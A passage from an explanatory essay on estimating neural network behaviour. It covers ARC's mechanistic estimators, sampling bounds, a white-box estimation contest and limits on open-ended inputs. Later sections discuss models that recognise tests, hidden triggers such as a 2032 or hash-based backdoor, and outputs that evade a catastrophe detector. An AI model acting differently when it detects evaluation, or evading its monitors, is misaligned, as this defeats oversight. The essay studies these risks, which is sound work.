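Suppose four noisy copies have accuracies of 95%, 88%, 74% and 61%. A method that always returns 95.3% has a typical error of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 points for sampling 10,000 inputs per copy. To compete with sampling, a method has to track how the noise damages the computation, which requires more than explaining why the original network usually succeeds. ARC used noisy copies in this way to assess its own estimates for the 32-weight network.

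Noisy copies of a network are all similar to the original, so a method might depend on features peculiar to that network. ARC regards averaging over networks from separate training runs as a better test, though it takes more compute. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* averages the squared error over networks whose weights are entirely random. These networks have no trained mechanism to explain, so estimating their outputs well is different from understanding a trained network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* nevertheless conjectures that mechanistic methods can match any other estimate if they also have the record of how training selected the weights. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

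Random noise also differs from deliberate changes such as training, so good predictions for noisy copies don't guarantee good predictions of further training. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes a game-playing network whose weights a language model wrote. A single update by a standard training method removed most of the network's success, even when the weights were robust to noise. Training moves many weights together in a direction determined by the loss, while the effects of independent noise partly cancel.

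### Language models that read weights

Recent studies have tested whether a language model can predict a network's behaviour from a printed list of its weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a model to simulate very small transformers it had not seen before. The model reached 99% accuracy, but only when a program divided each run into five steps and carried out the non-linear operations itself. When the model had to work through a whole block of hidden units at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, a score it could reach by ignoring the block's weights. A simulator like this can handle altered weights because it repeats the network's arithmetic, which also makes it a slower and less accurate substitute for running the altered network.

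Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) came closer to an explanation in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had written the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights non-zero. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated the weights into a short program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

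This network was unusually easy to interpret because Astra had designed it as a set of rules. Astra recovered the layout of the board from networks that Goworek and colleagues trained on three new games, but mostly missed what the actions did. A translated program reproduces the original network's moves, but it can't be used to predict how the network will behave after its weights change unless the translator has recorded which weights each rule depends on.

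In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested directly whether a reader would notice such a change. Ahmed took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and rearranged its outputs so that the four kinds of vehicle appeared in new places. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly found from the altered weights that those four outputs belonged together. But it named the outputs from its memory of the dataset's usual category order, so every pair it interpreted was wrong.

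Language models have had more success at choosing edits. For *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) wrote the grading rules before each experiment, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two failing control networks. One never got a simulated car to the top of a hill, and the other made a simulated spacecraft hover instead of land. Claude proposed one edit to each network, and success over 1,024 attempts rose from 0% to 100% for the car and from 0% to 85.6% for the spacecraft.

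These were real predictions, since the edits came before the tests. But they provide less evidence about the trained mechanisms than the scores might make it seem, because both edited networks implement textbook controllers. Claude could have succeeded by replacing the network's strategy with a known one, without understanding why the old strategy failed.

A successful edit does not confirm a diagnosis either. Kundu repeated an experiment by MIT researchers on a small language model that often got stuck in loops while solving mathematics problems. The original study traced the looping to one internal pattern, and removing it raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude changed only the output stage and raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Kundu also found that one of Claude's changes, making the choice of words more random, alone raised the score to about 21%. Since two different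 edits repaired the same behaviour, neither result shows that its edit removed the original cause.

An edit can also repair one behaviour and damage another. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of editing, reports that language models still lack the precision to repair networks without such side effects. If a network has a finite input domain, rerunning every input after the edit will find any wrong answers the edit introduced.

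## Input spaces too large to enumerate

The number of possible inputs can become too large for any computer to test, even when the task stays the same. A computer that takes about two minutes to test one of the maximum-finding networks of Gross and colleagues on every sequence of four numbers would need about 10^25 years for sequences of twenty, although the task is still to find the largest number.

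### Dijkstra's multiplier

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument that some input spaces are too large to test exhaustively in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He considered a hardware device that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers, which has 2^54 possible input pairs, or about 18 million billion. If each multiplication takes tens of microseconds, testing every pair takes more than 10,000 years.

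The device will compute only a tiny fraction of these products over its lifetime. Dijkstra pointed out that its users still need every possible product to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for. He concluded that no one can show that the device is correct by treating it as a black box, so a convincing argument has to use its internal structure.

Dijkstra's argument still holds, although faster hardware has made his figures out of date. At a billion multiplications a second, testing the 2^54 pairs would take about 208 days, or five hours on a thousand such devices. But a thousandfold increase in speed allows only about ten more bits of input in the same time. There are 2^128 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, and testing them all on a million of these devices would take about 10^16 years.

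Networks usually have too many input bits to test exhaustively. One that reads 256 numbers of 32 bits each has 2^8192 possible inputs. Its average behavior is still precisely defined if we specify how likely each input is.

### What a clean test run rules out

Random sampling replaces the full list with N inputs drawn from that distribution. If the network fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 - p)^N, which is close to e^(-pN). This drops to 5% when pN is about 3, so after N runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N.

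| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of such a clean run if the true rate is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 5% |

This calculation does not depend on the size of the input space. Ten thousand runs without an error justify the same limit for a network with 2^24 possible inputs as for one with 2^8192, which is why sampling is so hard to improve on for ordinary questions about accuracy.

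Sampling is much less useful for rare failures. A million clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in a million, so the network could still fail 3,000 times in a billion requests. Lowering this upper limit on the failure rate to one in a billion takes three billion clean runs. The limit also holds only for the mix of inputs the tester sampled from.

### Multiplying probabilities

ARC's mechanistic estimates lack the guarantee of a proof but avoid its compounding worst-case errors. ARC gives a simple example of how such an estimate could improve on sampling. A program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is about 10^-18. Measuring the conditions separately takes roughly three million samples, whereas observing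 the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one unusual kind of input triggers all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million samples would probably include a few such inputs, but measuring each condition separately would not show whether they occurred together.

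### Passing a distribution through a random network

For one class of networks, ARC has an estimator that needs no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a ReLU to the results. Each layer has width n, the number of units in it. The weights are random and untrained, and each input to the network consists of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of a particular network.

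Instead of following individual inputs, the algorithm keeps a summary of how the values in each layer are distributed. In one of its simpler versions, the summary consists of the mean of every unit and the covariance of every pair, which measures how far two values rise and fall together:

1. The inputs all have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance between any two of them is 0.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns the list of means m into Wm and the table of covariances C into WCWᵀ. These formulas are exact.
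3. The algorithm then treats the value entering each ReLU as normally distributed. Standard formulas give the mean and variance of what comes out. If a value has mean 0 and standard deviation s, for example, its average after the ReLU is about 0.399s.
4. For two different units, the algorithm multiplies their covariance by the chance that the first is active and by the chance that the second is. If both have mean 0, the covariance shrinks to a quarter.
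5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each layer and returns the means at the output.

The assumption in step 3 is true at the first layer, because weighted sums of normal values are normal. It fails later on, since a ReLU turns about half of its values into zero. A tiny network shows the size of the error. If x and y are independent standard normal inputs, the network computes

```
ReLU( ReLU(x) - ReLU(y) )
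```

The inner difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.826. If it were normally distributed, the average output would be 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is about 17% too high.

The algorithm's errors are much smaller for wide networks, because each value entering a later ReLU is a sum of n terms with random weights, and sums of many weakly related terms are close to normal. The algorithm can also correct for the remaining departure from a normal distribution by tracking higher cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances. The third describes how lopsided the distribution is, including across combinations of three units. Every order above the second is zero for a normal distribution. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows.

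The covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width, but a unit's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink as the width grows. An approximation that works for pairs of units is therefore too crude for single units. ARC's researchers calculate the single-unit terms separately and, for odd K, keep one extra total from the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

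### The saving from not running the network

One run of the network takes about n² multiplications per layer. Updating the covariances takes about n³, as much as n runs, but the squared error is proportional to 1/n², which sampling would need about n² runs to match. For the same error, it therefore takes about 1/n as much computation as sampling, ignoring constants that may be large.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that this factor can be achieved at higher accuracies too. A complete table of third cumulants has n³ entries at width n, or almost 17 million at width 256, so the faster version of the algorithm stores the table as products of smaller ones. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a polynomial activation function, whereas the experiments used ReLUs.

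In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions were more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. They sometimes matched sampling's squared error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. Measuring errors this small required a reference of about 17 billion ordinary runs of each network.

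These are counts of arithmetic operations. ARC acknowledges that its algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

The rare-event results address the weakness of sampling more directly. ARC's researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test that returns 1 when a value is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 runs. Under the 3/N rule, that many runs without the event could rule out only probabilities above about 1 in 1,900. For events with a probability near 1 in 570,000, the estimator's typical error was below 30% of the true value. It outperformed every alternative they tested down to probabilities of about 1 in 50 million.

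In a random network, though, an event like this lies at the far end of a nearly normal distribution, and the estimator starts from a normal distribution. A trained network might fail rarely for a different reason, such as a few units that respond only to one unusual combination of inputs. The experiment doesn't show that the method would find such a failure.

### Depth, narrow layers and training

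Each layer's approximation feeds the next, so errors build up. ARC's researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this bound. Sampling error does not increase with depth. With eight hidden layers at width 256, the fourth-order version already did worse than sampling for the same amount of computation.

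Narrow networks are a problem because sums of a few terms are not close to normal. Tracking higher cumulants in these networks can even make the estimate worse. Greater width helps, but someone studying a finished network cannot change its width. Matching sampling remains an open problem when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

Training creates the largest gap between these results and the networks people use. It can make particular high-order relationships between units important, and the algorithm cannot identify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the estimator after each adjustment of the weights, using some form of advice about the structure that training just added. One proposal is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random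 draw. ARC doubts that this works as stated, since a network could begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that hides any structure.

Training can make even a tiny network hard to analyse, as happened with the 432-weight network. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, which rules out most real-world datasets.

### Sampling wins at 32 layers

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem to outsiders in 2026. In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, each entry is a program that receives the weights of random networks and estimates the average value of every unit in the last layer. The score, where lower is better, is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, subject to a minimum share. The rules allow sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid it.

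Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each. The budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* later reported that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes one team's switch from propagating covariances to sampling. The team first tried three refinements of step 4 in its covariance-propagation estimator, but none helped. The theoretically exact one did worst, apparently because two errors in the simpler version partly cancel. Plain sampling with 5,000 runs then beat the estimator by a factor of 4.4. The team improved the sampling by pairing every input with its negative, which makes the sample mean exactly zero, and by adjusting the inputs so that their covariances were also exact. The final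 score was 23 times better than the original estimator's.

Other entries chose their inputs even more carefully. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of directions spread very evenly over a sphere and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. Another contestant proved that a set of this kind with 66,048 points is within 0.024% of the best possible fixed set of that size, under an idealised model of the networks and with no negative weights. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, concludes that further gains must come from runs that need less computation or from using the networks' weights.

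In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi used the weights to correct a sample of this kind. The team estimated the averages at the ninth layer analytically, compared them with the sampled averages, and used the difference to adjust the result at the last layer. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, this reduced the final error by 17.6%. The team's purely mechanistic entry had 77% less error at layer 32 than ARC's third-order method, but its error was still almost eight times that from the evenly spread inputs.

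This evidence about what works comes from contestants who chose to publish. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions a scan of 1,405 graded submissions. Of these, 864 scored better than the one the same author had documented, and nearly all of those 864 had no write-up.

### Estimates from the weights win at 16

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs per network, but this time cumulant methods did better than sampling. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a cumulant estimator that ranked around tenth in September and reports that such methods beat pure sampling about 200-fold.

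ARC's conjecture about depth fits both results. A sample of 65,000 runs has a squared error of 1/65,000 of the variance. Ignoring the unknown constant, the conjectured limit for a third-order method is

```
Phase 1:  (32/256)^3   = 1/512
Phase 2:  (16/1,024)^3 = 1/262,144
```

The first is much worse than sampling and the second is better. Phase 2 also has the same ratio of depth to width, 1/64, as ARC's own experiments with four layers at width 256. The contest therefore doesn't show that either approach is better in general, and the first round's result may have more to do with the shape of the networks than with sampling.

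The 504aldo estimator also departs from pure deduction. ARC's third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo uses a compressed version. Tracking the fourth cumulants would have taken too much computation, but part of them is nearly proportional to the covariances. The estimator uses this pattern, with one constant per layer fitted to eight public networks, which roughly halves the error. Nobody has explained why the pattern holds. Relying on the estimate for a new network therefore means assuming that the network resembles those eight, and mechanistic estimation is supposed to avoid this kind of inference from examples.

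These were standings on a public leaderboard. The prize ranking depends on a rerun with networks no contestant had seen. A contestant on AIcrowd's forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's work on random networks is part of a much broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. In ARC's formulation, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation at most proportional to the weights in length, such that for any number N:

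```
computing time  is at most proportional to  N runs of the network
squared error   is at most                  (variance of one run) / N
```

The estimator never does worse than N random samples that use about as much compute. The limit on its error is an average over random contexts, which prevent an explanation from just containing the answer. ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling, because some networks contain real randomness that can be found only by running them. It expects a method that always matches sampling or better to do much better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

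The principle rests on the idea that an average far from what chance would produce must have a cause in the structure, and that an explanation can point to that cause. This makes the principle hard to refute, because if an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC's answer is that the estimator's explanation must have been incomplete. It would also be hard to prove that no suitable estimator exists, since "mechanistic" has no formal definition.

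So far the support comes mainly from problems without trained weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) developed estimators that compete with sampling on several such problems, including estimating the fraction of variable assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

ARC also tried to replace the informal principle with a stronger, formal one. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N for N samples, so its sum over all N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite, which requires its squared error to fall slightly faster than 1/N. Researchers or AI systems could then have searched for estimators with this property without defining "mechanistic".

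A speed-up of this kind is not always possible. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Lean and published on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026). They report that it does not refute the matching sampling principle itself, and they consider it only a small setback for their wider programme. The formal property would have been an imperfect substitute anyway, because sampling with evenly spread inputs often has it too, yet reveals nothing about why a network behaves as it does.

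### Searching for a single failure

Even a very small estimated failure rate doesn't settle whether the network fails on any input. Computer scientists usually study that question through 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition has the form "a or b or c", where any of the three may have a "not" in front of it. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n attempts.

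The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. An algorithm might reduce 2^n to something like 2^(n/10), but the exponent would always grow in proportion to n. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow described OpenAI's result, which came with a machine-checked proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The notation 2^o(n) means the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

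This might seem to promise a complete check of a network in far less time than running every input. The difficulty is in translating the network into 3-SAT. Each condition can mention only three variables, so the translation needs a new variable for the output of every logic gate. For a gate that computes c = "a and b", the conditions are

```
(not a) or (not b) or c
a or (not c)
b or (not c)
```

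ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE has 8 inputs and 15 gates. Its translation has 23 variables and 46 conditions, including one that requires the final output to be FALSE. Any setting of the variables that met all the conditions would include an input on which the circuit outputs FALSE. Enumeration has to check only 2^8 = 256 cases, because the inputs determine the value of every gate.

Testing every input to a network with n input bits and m gates takes roughly m × 2^n steps, while the new algorithms take 2^o(n + m). The new algorithms are faster for large problems if the number of gates grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Neural networks have many more gates than that, since a single layer with n inputs and n units needs about n² multiplications.

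The networks that find the largest of four numbers take 24-bit inputs, and one run takes about 12,500 multiplications. At 32-bit precision, the ordinary method of multiplying needs at least 576 gates for each multiplication, so a 3-SAT encoding with one variable per gate would have more than seven million variables. Even if a 3-SAT algorithm took only 2^√N steps for N variables, which would be a huge improvement on 2^N, it would need more than 2^2,600 steps, while exhaustive testing needs 2^24 runs.

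These are worst-case figures, and a particular network may have structure that makes the search much easier. The refutation also leaves open whether some other algorithm could search any circuit in time that depends mainly on its inputs. But even a fast search would only determine whether a failure exists. Calculating the accuracy requires counting the failures, which is generally harder than finding one.

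## Why the results do not carry over to open-ended inputs

Five conditions made the small networks testable. The tester could list every input, had a formula for the correct answer, and knew how often each input occurred. The tester could also check an explanation of the weights against the complete table, and the network would never receive an input that the test had left out. None of these conditions holds for a system with open-ended inputs, such as a chatbot that takes free text or an agent that browses websites and runs programs.

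### No list and no answer key

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. At a million runs a second, a computer would need about 32 years to run every three-token prompt and about 3 million years to run every four-token prompt. An agent's inputs also depend on its earlier actions. For example, the page it reads next depends on the link it chose. A complete list of its inputs would have to include every way the world might respond to those actions.

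When a domain is too large to test exhaustively, sampling can still estimate a model's accuracy, because the precision of a sample doesn't depend on the size of the domain. But measuring accuracy, or proving a bound on it, requires a rule for what counts as correct. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, that rule is one line of code. No such rule determines whether a summary of a contract is accurate enough or whether advice about a job offer is good, and competent people disagree about both.

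The usual substitute is a second program that judges the outputs. ARC describes a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a group of language models that investigate each output and label it catastrophic or not. This makes the claim exact, but it is now a claim about the judge's verdicts. Suppose someone proves that the judge flags at most one output in a million. If it catches half of all harmful outputs, at most two in a million are harmful. If it catches 1% of them, the limit rises to 100 in a million. If the network has learned to produce harmful outputs that the judge never flags, the proof sets no limit on them. ARC accepts that a network smarter than its detector could do this.

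In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) says that defining the catastrophe would remain a problem even if someone could calculate its probability. According to the personal account of ARC's research, this is the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan needs a mathematical function that scores how good outputs, or states of the world, are. Among other things, the function has to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that only persuade the user that it has improved.

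### An unknown mix of inputs

An average also depends on how often each input occurs. Gross and colleagues gave every sequence of four numbers the same probability, but nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people ask for homework help. ARC's researcher accepts that someone has to measure this from samples. He thinks sampling the inputs is safe because nothing has shaped them to look good to testers, as training may have shaped the network. ARC would therefore learn the distribution of inputs from data and analyse only the network mechanistically.

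For example, suppose the input is a single number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the network fails when the number is above 3. If the true mean is 0, the failure rate is 0.135%, and a sample of 100 inputs will probably contain no failures. But those 100 inputs are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.1, and putting that estimate into the formula for a bell curve gives a failure rate between about 0.10% and 0.19%.

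The improvement depends on assuming a bell curve. A Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and it exceeds 3 about 0.72% of the time, five times the rate for the bell curve. Nobody knows the shape of the distribution for prompts, and rare failures depend on the part of it that samples cover worst. The mix of prompts can also change, which can make a rare failure common. Hilton gives this as the main reason to care about tiny failure probabilities.

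One way to make the distribution exact is to define it as the output of a particular text-generating network. One objection, raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by a former ARC researcher, is that the generator learned from real data, so someone would then have to explain its behaviour too.

### Checking an account without a complete table

In the small cases, the complete table showed when an account of the weights was wrong or incomplete. The full record of logits exposed the gap in the Pizza formula, and the known accuracy of the permutation networks showed that the 0% coset bound was not due to errors by the networks. There is no complete table for a language model, so an account of one can fit every input that researchers try and still be wrong about the others without their detecting the error.

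*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigated how far experiments can make up for the missing table. The researchers tested claims that some set of at most k attention heads carries the answer. To test one set, they ran a model on two prompts with different answers and copied the outputs of those heads from one run into the other. The test succeeded if the model then preferred the answer to the prompt the copied outputs came from.

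The researchers started with cases small enough to calculate exactly. For each of six versions of GPT-2 small, an older language model, they computed the success rate of all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They could then check how often a statistical method supported a false claim.

The usual method is to estimate each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set passes the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. When there are many candidate sets, one can easily pass by luck. He et al. instead collected evidence until it was strong enough to allow for the number of candidates, and they accepted no such false claim in 3,600 trials.

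They then applied the rule to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, for which they had no exact table. Before each test, they recorded the claim and a predicted range for the number of runs. The tests established 220 of the 223 claims, and the number of runs fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. Three related models recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the medium-sized one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

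Testing the statistical method against exact tables was a good use of small cases, because He and colleagues could then use the method without a table. But the claims about large models cover much less than the table of a small network does. Each concerns prompts of a fixed kind, for a task with known answers. Without such narrow tasks, the method would have no answer key or input distribution. A set of heads that succeeds on 91% of prompt pairs also leaves the other 9% unexplained. Claims close to the threshold take many more runs to settle. A success rate a tenth of a percentage point above it takes about 100 times as many runs as one a full point above.

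The tests also don't show that a set of heads is the only correct description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists as an open question how much confidence to place in one description when several explain the same behaviour.

### When a model can recognise a test

An unaltered network whose outputs depend only on its current input can't behave well in an exhaustive test and badly afterwards. Free text is different because a prompt can contain clues about whether it is part of a test.

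Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally unless it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that the other details don't fit. Cryptographic hash functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, allow a harder version. If a model misbehaved only on inputs whose hash began with a long string of zeros, testers might be unable to find such an input even if they knew the rule.

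AI systems may already recognise some tests. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, writes that they are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated", a broad claim for which he gives no measurements there. If this is true of even some models, a test run without failures no longer gives an upper bound on those models' failure rate in use, and running more tests that they can recognise does not fix this.

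Hilton proposes making the search for a trigger easier. Testers could randomise the names and events in articles written as if from 2032, rather than try to write a single convincing one, so that a small share of the articles would set off the trigger. An estimator would then use the model's internal structure to calculate how often the trigger fires, even if no sampled article had set it off.

Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried a much simpler version on transformers with one to four layers. They estimated how often a model would predict a chosen token when the true frequency was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each method to about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and checked the estimates against roughly a billion samples. The best methods searched for inputs likely to produce the token. A method based on the model's final internal values did worse, though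 better than ordinary sampling. So the experiments don't yet favour looking inside the model, but they also contain nothing as hard to find as the 2032 trigger.

### Claims about goals

People often want to know an AI system's goal because it would let them predict the system's behaviour in new situations. Even in a small environment, a complete record of behaviour isn't enough to determine that goal.

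In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The agent's policy specifies what it does in every state, so it is equivalent to a complete table. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) examines how to infer rewards from behaviour and shows that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, even when the entire policy is known. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, because all actions are then equally good.

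Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the size of this ambiguity for agents that choose at random but favour better actions. Random choices reveal more than fixed ones because their probabilities show how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only n × (k - 1) independent numbers, which leaves one number per state undetermined.

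Take an agent in a house with two rooms, where it can stay or switch rooms. It counts the value of the next room at half weight, and it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the total value of that action. These two sets of rewards produce the same policy:

| Room and action | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left room, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left room, switch | 0 | -1 |
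| Right room, stay | 0 | 1 |
| Right room, switch | 0 | 2 |

Agent A is indifferent, so it chooses each action half the time in both rooms. For agent B, being in the right room is worth 2 more than being in the left one. Compared with staying, switching from left to right loses 1 and gains half of 2, while switching from right to left gains 1 and loses half of 2. The two actions are therefore equally good in either room, so agent B also chooses each half the time.

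When the door is locked, choosing "switch" leaves the agent where it is but still earns the same reward. Agent A continues to choose at random. Agent B chooses "stay" 73% of the time in the left room and "switch" 73% of the time in the right room. No one could have predicted this difference from the agents' complete policies with the door unlocked.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments, such as the unlocked and locked houses, determines its rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) developed an algorithm that chooses which environments to observe the agent in.

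The proof by Cao and colleagues requires both environments to have the same states and actions. Two observed rooms don't determine the reward for a third. Suppose a delivery robot always returns to its charger, which is at the right-hand end of every corridor in the test. "Reach the charger" and "reach the right-hand end" give identical rewards in all of those corridors, so further observations there can't distinguish the two goals. Moving the charger would distinguish them, but the original test didn't include that situation. With open-ended inputs, nobody can list all the situations in which two goals might give different rewards.

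The theory also gives a reason to doubt that a goal that fits an agent's behaviour is its real goal. Cao and colleagues show that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is optimal for some reward function. Finding a reward function that fits is therefore no evidence that the system represents any goal.

An account of the weights can show, for example, that the robot's choices depend on the charger's position, but for a small network it is easier to move the charger and run the network again. Internal evidence can be more useful for language models, but it still doesn't establish the model's goal. In an experiment by He and colleagues, removing one pattern from the internal values of five models reduced refusals of harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Refusal rates alone could not have shown that the refusals depended on that pattern. But the experiment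 doesn't show whether a model refuses to prevent harm or to earn its trainers' approval. Those goals might lead to different behaviour when the model concludes that no one is checking.

### Proofs found by machine

Work on small networks may still be useful for large ones. Gross's case for compact proofs, for instance, doesn't assume that large networks use the same mechanisms as small ones. He told Filan that an AI system could search for the proofs and a separate program could check them. Each proof's score would depend on its length and the strength of its bound, so a plausible but false explanation could not raise it. He contrasted this with an OpenAI project in which one language model labelled another's neurons, where it is hard to know how far to trust the labels.

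Gross also thinks weak claims can be worth proving. For example, if a browser provably never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button, attackers can't run arbitrary code in it, because such code could print. Similarly, he hopes a short proof that a second model would approve a network's outputs might reveal which parts of the network matter for real safety. The analogy is encouraging, but "safe" lacks the exact definition that a browser's print command has.

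Automated search would save labour, but it would not supply the missing input distribution. Gross suggests proving a claim about sequences drawn uniformly up to some length, since these include every prompt of that length that anyone might type. But nearly all random sequences of tokens are gibberish, so a network could fail on every meaningful prompt and still succeed on 99.9999% of sequences. To cover ordinary text, the proof would have to rule out every failure, which is the hardest claim to prove because worst-case errors compound.

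Gross doesn't expect useful proofs about deployed models in their current form. He thinks such proofs might be possible when the stakes justify retraining a model to make them easier. In most cases, he would rather have an AI system write an ordinary program and then prove it correct. That seems the most promising use of proofs, because the program can have a precise specification and a restricted set of inputs even if the system that wrote it has neither.

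### ARC's bet on explanations without guarantees

ARC still aims to explain whole networks, but without the guarantee. Christiano returned as its executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to explain why a network performs well in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do on other inputs, and train future networks on those predictions. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he rates at less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

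Christiano's 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* separates facts about computation from facts about data. In a purely computational system, such as a network playing chess against a known opponent, he thinks researchers should be able to explain everything, including how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning. An explanation can take facts about the world as given, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The danger is that someone might also take it as given that the model behaves well. Christiano answers that this assumption is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would rule it out. In an earlier exchange, the critic had doubted that such a preference would reliably force an explanation of deceptive behaviour, which may have no effect on the model's measured performance. Christiano's answer is reasonable,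 but nobody has tested it on a trained network with real data.

In the large case, unlike the small ones, the weights might also be too scrambled to analyze. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis would reveal more than its inputs and outputs. According to the personal account from ARC, reading the finished weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled in this way. ARC proposes building the explanation during training to avoid this problem.

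There is little evidence yet that the plan works on structured networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes a first attempt to train with mechanistic estimates, in which a small network learned to imitate a random one. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The personal account admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding and using structure, and calls continued failure on toy examples "a huge red flag".

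### Results, methods and standards of evidence

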